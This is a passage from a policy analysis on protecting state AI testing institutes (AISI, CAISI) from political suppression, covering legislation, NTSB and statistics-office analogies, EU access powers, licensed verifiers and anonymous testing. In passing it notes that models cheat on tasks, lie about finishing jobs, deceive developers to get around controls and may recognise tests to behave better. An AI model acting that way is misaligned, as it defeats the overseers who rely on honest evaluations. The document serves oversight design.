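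The protection is weak, however. The director would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so a secretary could replace one who insisted on publishing. Nothing in the text would stop the White House from giving sensitive tests to other agencies, as Executive Order 14409 did. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. A statute also doesn't guarantee that an agency will survive. The Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development in 2025, although Congress had established it by law in 1998.

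One clause could make CAISI less open. It would exempt information that a developer gives the center from freedom-of-information requests and let the center publish it only with the developer's consent. The clause plainly covers a company's documents, but a developer might argue that it also covers test results from an unreleased model, since the center could not have produced them without the company's help. Congress could settle this by stating that the center owns its findings.

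Obernolte himself called $20m "insufficient". He proposed $100m a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. According to Transformer, House rules prevented the bill from exceeding a $20m ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the 15-person limit on technical experts the center could hire outside the usual pay rules.

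#### The larger bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a more ambitious discussion draft by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would have authorized $100m a year for three years and moved CAISI out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department. The center could also have charged large developers fees and spent the money without asking Congress again. That would have made it harder for a White House to cut off the center's money, but it would also have made the center partly dependent on the companies it tests. The commerce secretary would still have chosen the director, and the center's legal basis would have expired after three years.

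The draft also had the center license private organizations to audit developers. Licensing auditors would give a testing agency more power, but it would also give companies more reason to lobby the people who run it.

Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the draft as a bill, largely because it would have overridden many state AI laws. In July they introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, which leaves CAISI out of the licensing and gives the job to a new Commerce official.

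None of these bills seems close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. But some lawmakers are still interested. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus in November, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026).

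### Distance from ministers

#### Accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. When it began work in 1967, it was attached to the Transportation Department, whose regulators and air traffic controllers it sometimes had to criticize. Congress separated the two by law in 1974, finding that such investigators had to be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies.

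The law protects the board's independence in several ways. Its five members serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The board must send Congress a copy of any budget request when it sends the request to the White House, so lawmakers can see what the president's officials cut. It must also publish its accident reports.

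Like AISI and CAISI, the US National Transportation Safety Board can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, so it is a closer model for them than a regulator would be. But the transportation secretary must respond to the board's recommendations within 90 days, while nobody in the British or US government has to respond to the institutes. Manufacturers help with the board's investigations because they know their own aircraft best, but they may not release findings on their own. In 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to information about one investigation after the company discussed it with reporters.

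The main objection is that this protection may no longer work in the United States. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the board's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat whose term had not ended, and Brown sued. That same month the Supreme Court let the president keep members of two other independent boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals. A similar clause for CAISI's director might only delay a dismissal and make it more embarrassing. The board's other protections don't depend on the courts in the same way. Its duty to publish applies whoever its members are, and a missing crash report would be conspicuous because the public would already know about the crash.

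That last advantage would only partly carry over to AI, because a plane crash is public, but a state tester may be the only body outside the company that knows a model behaved badly.

#### Statisticians

Britain's official statisticians had a problem closer to AISI's, since ministers have an interest in when the public sees a bad inflation or crime figure. A 2007 law created the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament and not to a minister. It oversees the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and polices a code of practice for all official statistics. Under the code, statisticians decide what to publish and when, and they announce the dates in advance. Ministers could at first see most figures up to 24 hours early, but the ONS ended this early access for its own figures in 2017.

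The UK Statistics Authority has used its independence to criticize a minister. In 2017 its chair, David Norgrove, wrote a public letter accusing Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, of "a clear misuse of official statistics" over the cost of EU membership. It's hard to imagine AISI's directors writing such a letter to a cabinet minister, because they work in a government minister's department.

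Independence didn't protect the quality of the statistics office's work. So few people answered the official labor market survey that the office suspended some of the results in 2023. A 2025 review for the government blamed most of the problems with economic statistics on the office's own performance. An independent AISI could decline in the same way, and ministers would have fewer ways to fix it. It might also lose some of its influence on policy and its easy cooperation with the intelligence agencies.

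In August 2025 Trump dismissed the US commissioner of labor statistics, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report, although the law gave her post a four-year term. The public still got the bad news because the bureau had released the report on a date announced long before, and the bureau went on publishing after her dismissal. CAISI has no fixed timetable for its reports, so officials could reportedly stop them without anyone noticing a missed date.

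### The power to demand a model

A tester independent of ministers would still need access to closed models. The European Union has gone furthest toward solving that problem. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The office may do so when the documents it has requested aren't enough to show whether a developer is obeying the law, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can demand access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

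Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. Four months is too short to judge how boldly it will enforce them.

This power addresses a developer's ability to refuse access, which is why AISI lost its early look at Mythos 5.1. But the Act applies to models on the EU market, so a company that offers a model only to selected American organizations might be able to keep it from European testers. A British law with the same scope could have covered the public Fable 5.1 but perhaps not Mythos 5.1. A developer facing a legal demand from London and a contrary request from the White House might also launch later in Britain, or not at all.

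The AI Office is no more independent of politicians than AISI is. It is part of the Commission, which negotiates trade with Washington and wants AI investment in Europe. It has no general duty to publish its evaluations, and the Act protects companies' trade secrets. Giving a state tester access to every model would achieve too little if the public learned no more than before.

### Other assessors

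#### Federally funded research centers

The Federation of American Scientists proposed outside assessors as a check on the NSA director's decisions under Executive Order 14409. The Pentagon would appoint research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the government funds but outside organizations run. These centers would assess the models, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

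These centers have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't need developers' money. The federation concedes that another stage of review would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centers already have defense contracts.

The proposal does less to protect the assessors from the government. A center that gets most of its income from the Pentagon has good reason not to annoy it, and in 2026 the Pentagon was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The cyber tests would also stay classified, so even if a second team caught a mistaken score, the public wouldn't know about the mistake.

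#### Licensed private verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the state license private verifiers and make the largest developers use them. A verifier would judge whether a company's safety practices were adequate to control catastrophic risks, and would report at least every six months. The main steps would be:

1. The company gives the verifier access to its staff, systems and unredacted records.
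2. The verifier sends its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time and describes any limits on its access.
3. The company publishes a copy within 30 days, and must describe and justify anything it removes.
4. If an official thinks the company has removed too much, the Commerce Department reviews the redactions.

Sending the report to the company and the government at the same time prevents the company from getting the findings softened before the government sees them. METR changed the emphasis and tone of its report on OpenAI's agents after OpenAI had read a draft. The review of redactions would also have given METR somewhere to complain when Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence.

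Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that competition would make verifiers better, because no developer wants one that is slow or incompetent. He also argues that the threat of losing a license would keep verifiers honest. But each developer would choose its own verifier, as plants chose their auditors in Gujarat, where the threat of losing a certificate didn't prevent false reports. Assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally and rechecking their work worked much better.

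The FRONTIER Act includes a version of the rechecks, since it would let the Commerce Department order a new assessment to reproduce a finding. Congress could add the other two reforms by charging developers a fee and assigning the verifiers itself. Companies would object that a verifier they hadn't chosen might leak secrets or know little about their systems. Congress could let them reject one or two candidates, but not keep rejecting candidates until they found a lenient one.

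The bill would also leave room for politics. The commerce secretary would appoint the official who grants and revokes the licenses, and the bill's text does not require the Senate to approve the appointment. An administration that disliked a developer or a verifier's findings could pressure that official.

The bill also wouldn't cover much ordinary misaligned behavior. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1bn of property, in a single incident. An agent's lie to a customer about finishing a job would rarely meet that definition. A company would have to report a model that deceived it to get around its controls, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

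King also criticizes the thresholds. Only companies with over $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in development spending over three years would need a licensed verifier, so a company with little revenue would be exempt however much it spent. The bill had gone no further than two committees by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### Steps that need no law

#### Buying models anonymously

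The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American nonprofit, usually buys the cars it crashes from ordinary dealers, so a manufacturer can't supply a specially strengthened one. AI testers could similarly open accounts that don't identify them. The developer then couldn't refuse access, send the tester to a better-behaved version of the model, or watch the tests as they happen.

Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emissions limits in the laboratory because their software recognized the official test. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University drove ordinary cars on public roads and found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model might also recognize a test, even if nobody programmed it to, so a state tester needs tasks that look ordinary as well as an anonymous account.

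Testing through anonymous accounts would have a modest cost. Opus 4.5 cost AISI an average of $12.50 per task on some hacking challenges. At that rate, 475 runs like those in its cheating study would cost about $6,000. An institute with £66m a year could afford longer tasks even if they cost many times more. The larger drawback is that the tester loses access to the full chain of thought and the unfiltered model. Some developers also check customers' identities before allowing sensitive work, and a government body that used false names to get around these checks would set a bad example. Anonymous accounts are therefore better suited to testing whether a model lies or cheats at everyday work than to testing hacking.

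#### Announcing tests and publishing on a fixed date

Medicine provides good evidence that unfavorable results often go unpublished when there is no public list of tests. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of antidepressants with the US drug regulator's files, which covered 74 trials. The regulator had judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. Turner's team could find the missing trials only because the regulator had a list.

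The same method would make suppression by a state tester visible. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 models, officials withheld three quarters of the alarms, and a model without a published alarm had about a 26% chance of having the bad trait. If the tester had instead announced every test and published every clean result, about 206 models would have an announced test but no result. Of these, 180 would have the trait, or 87%, the same share as among models with a published alarm.

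Officials could confuse readers by withholding clean results as well as bad ones. If they withheld half of the clean results, the chance that a missing result was bad would drop to about 37%. But they would then be withholding results for about 570 of the 1,000 models, which would be hard to explain as an ordinary delay.

Announcing a test could warn the developer, which might watch for it or adjust the model. AISI could avoid this with a general promise to test every major model for cheating and deception within, say, 60 days of its release and to publish the rates on day 90, without revealing its accounts or tasks. Keeping the promise would take staff time that AISI might prefer to spend on an urgent problem. The deadline would also create pressure to publish weak results, so the institute should be able to report that a test had failed and why.

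#### Testing with other countries

If two governments run a test together and both keep the data, neither can quietly change the result. AISI's part in assessing Kimi K3 gave this kind of assurance about CAISI's work. But a partnership protects against suppression only if each government may publish alone, because if both must agree, either one can block publication.

An international network already exists. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), it has ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the EU, and published shared practices for automated evaluations in February 2026. These practices make results easier to compare, but they don't oblige anyone to test a particular model or publish what they find. NIST also says that CAISI will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". Members could start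 with models already on sale, which they can all test without asking the U.S. government or the developer.

### Would any of this have changed 2026?

The proposals would have done most about the halt on publication and least about access to unreleased models.

| Event | Protection most likely to help | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns loses the top job at CAISI after four days | A fixed term, with removal only for stated reasons | Small: he may not have formally taken up the post, and courts might not enforce the limit |
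| Officials reportedly tell CAISI to stop publishing | A legal duty to publish on fixed dates | Large for unclassified results |
| Executive Order 14409 gives cyber tests to security agencies | Research centers as outside assessors | A check on errors, but no more openness |
| CAISI has little say over Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | A guaranteed place in White House discussions | A hearing, but no power over the decision |
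| The White House asks developers to keep new models from AISI | Anonymous tests of released models; a legal right of access | Partial: AISI could test the public versions, but probably not restricted ones |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would have made little difference to the most damaging of these events, because it lets a director whom the secretary can replace decide whether to publish. Changing "may" to "shall" in the publication clause, with an exception for dangerous details, would help the public more than the extra money. Officials could still try to classify everything, but they would have to justify on national security grounds withholding even findings such as a model's tendency to give deceptive reports about its work.

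Developers might respond to such a duty by withdrawing voluntary cooperation. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the duty to released models that the center tests with an ordinary customer's access. That would leave the center's private work on unreleased models unchanged.

AISI could adopt the same rule immediately, since no law prevents it and ministers have praised its openness. A later minister could cancel the timetable, but only in public.
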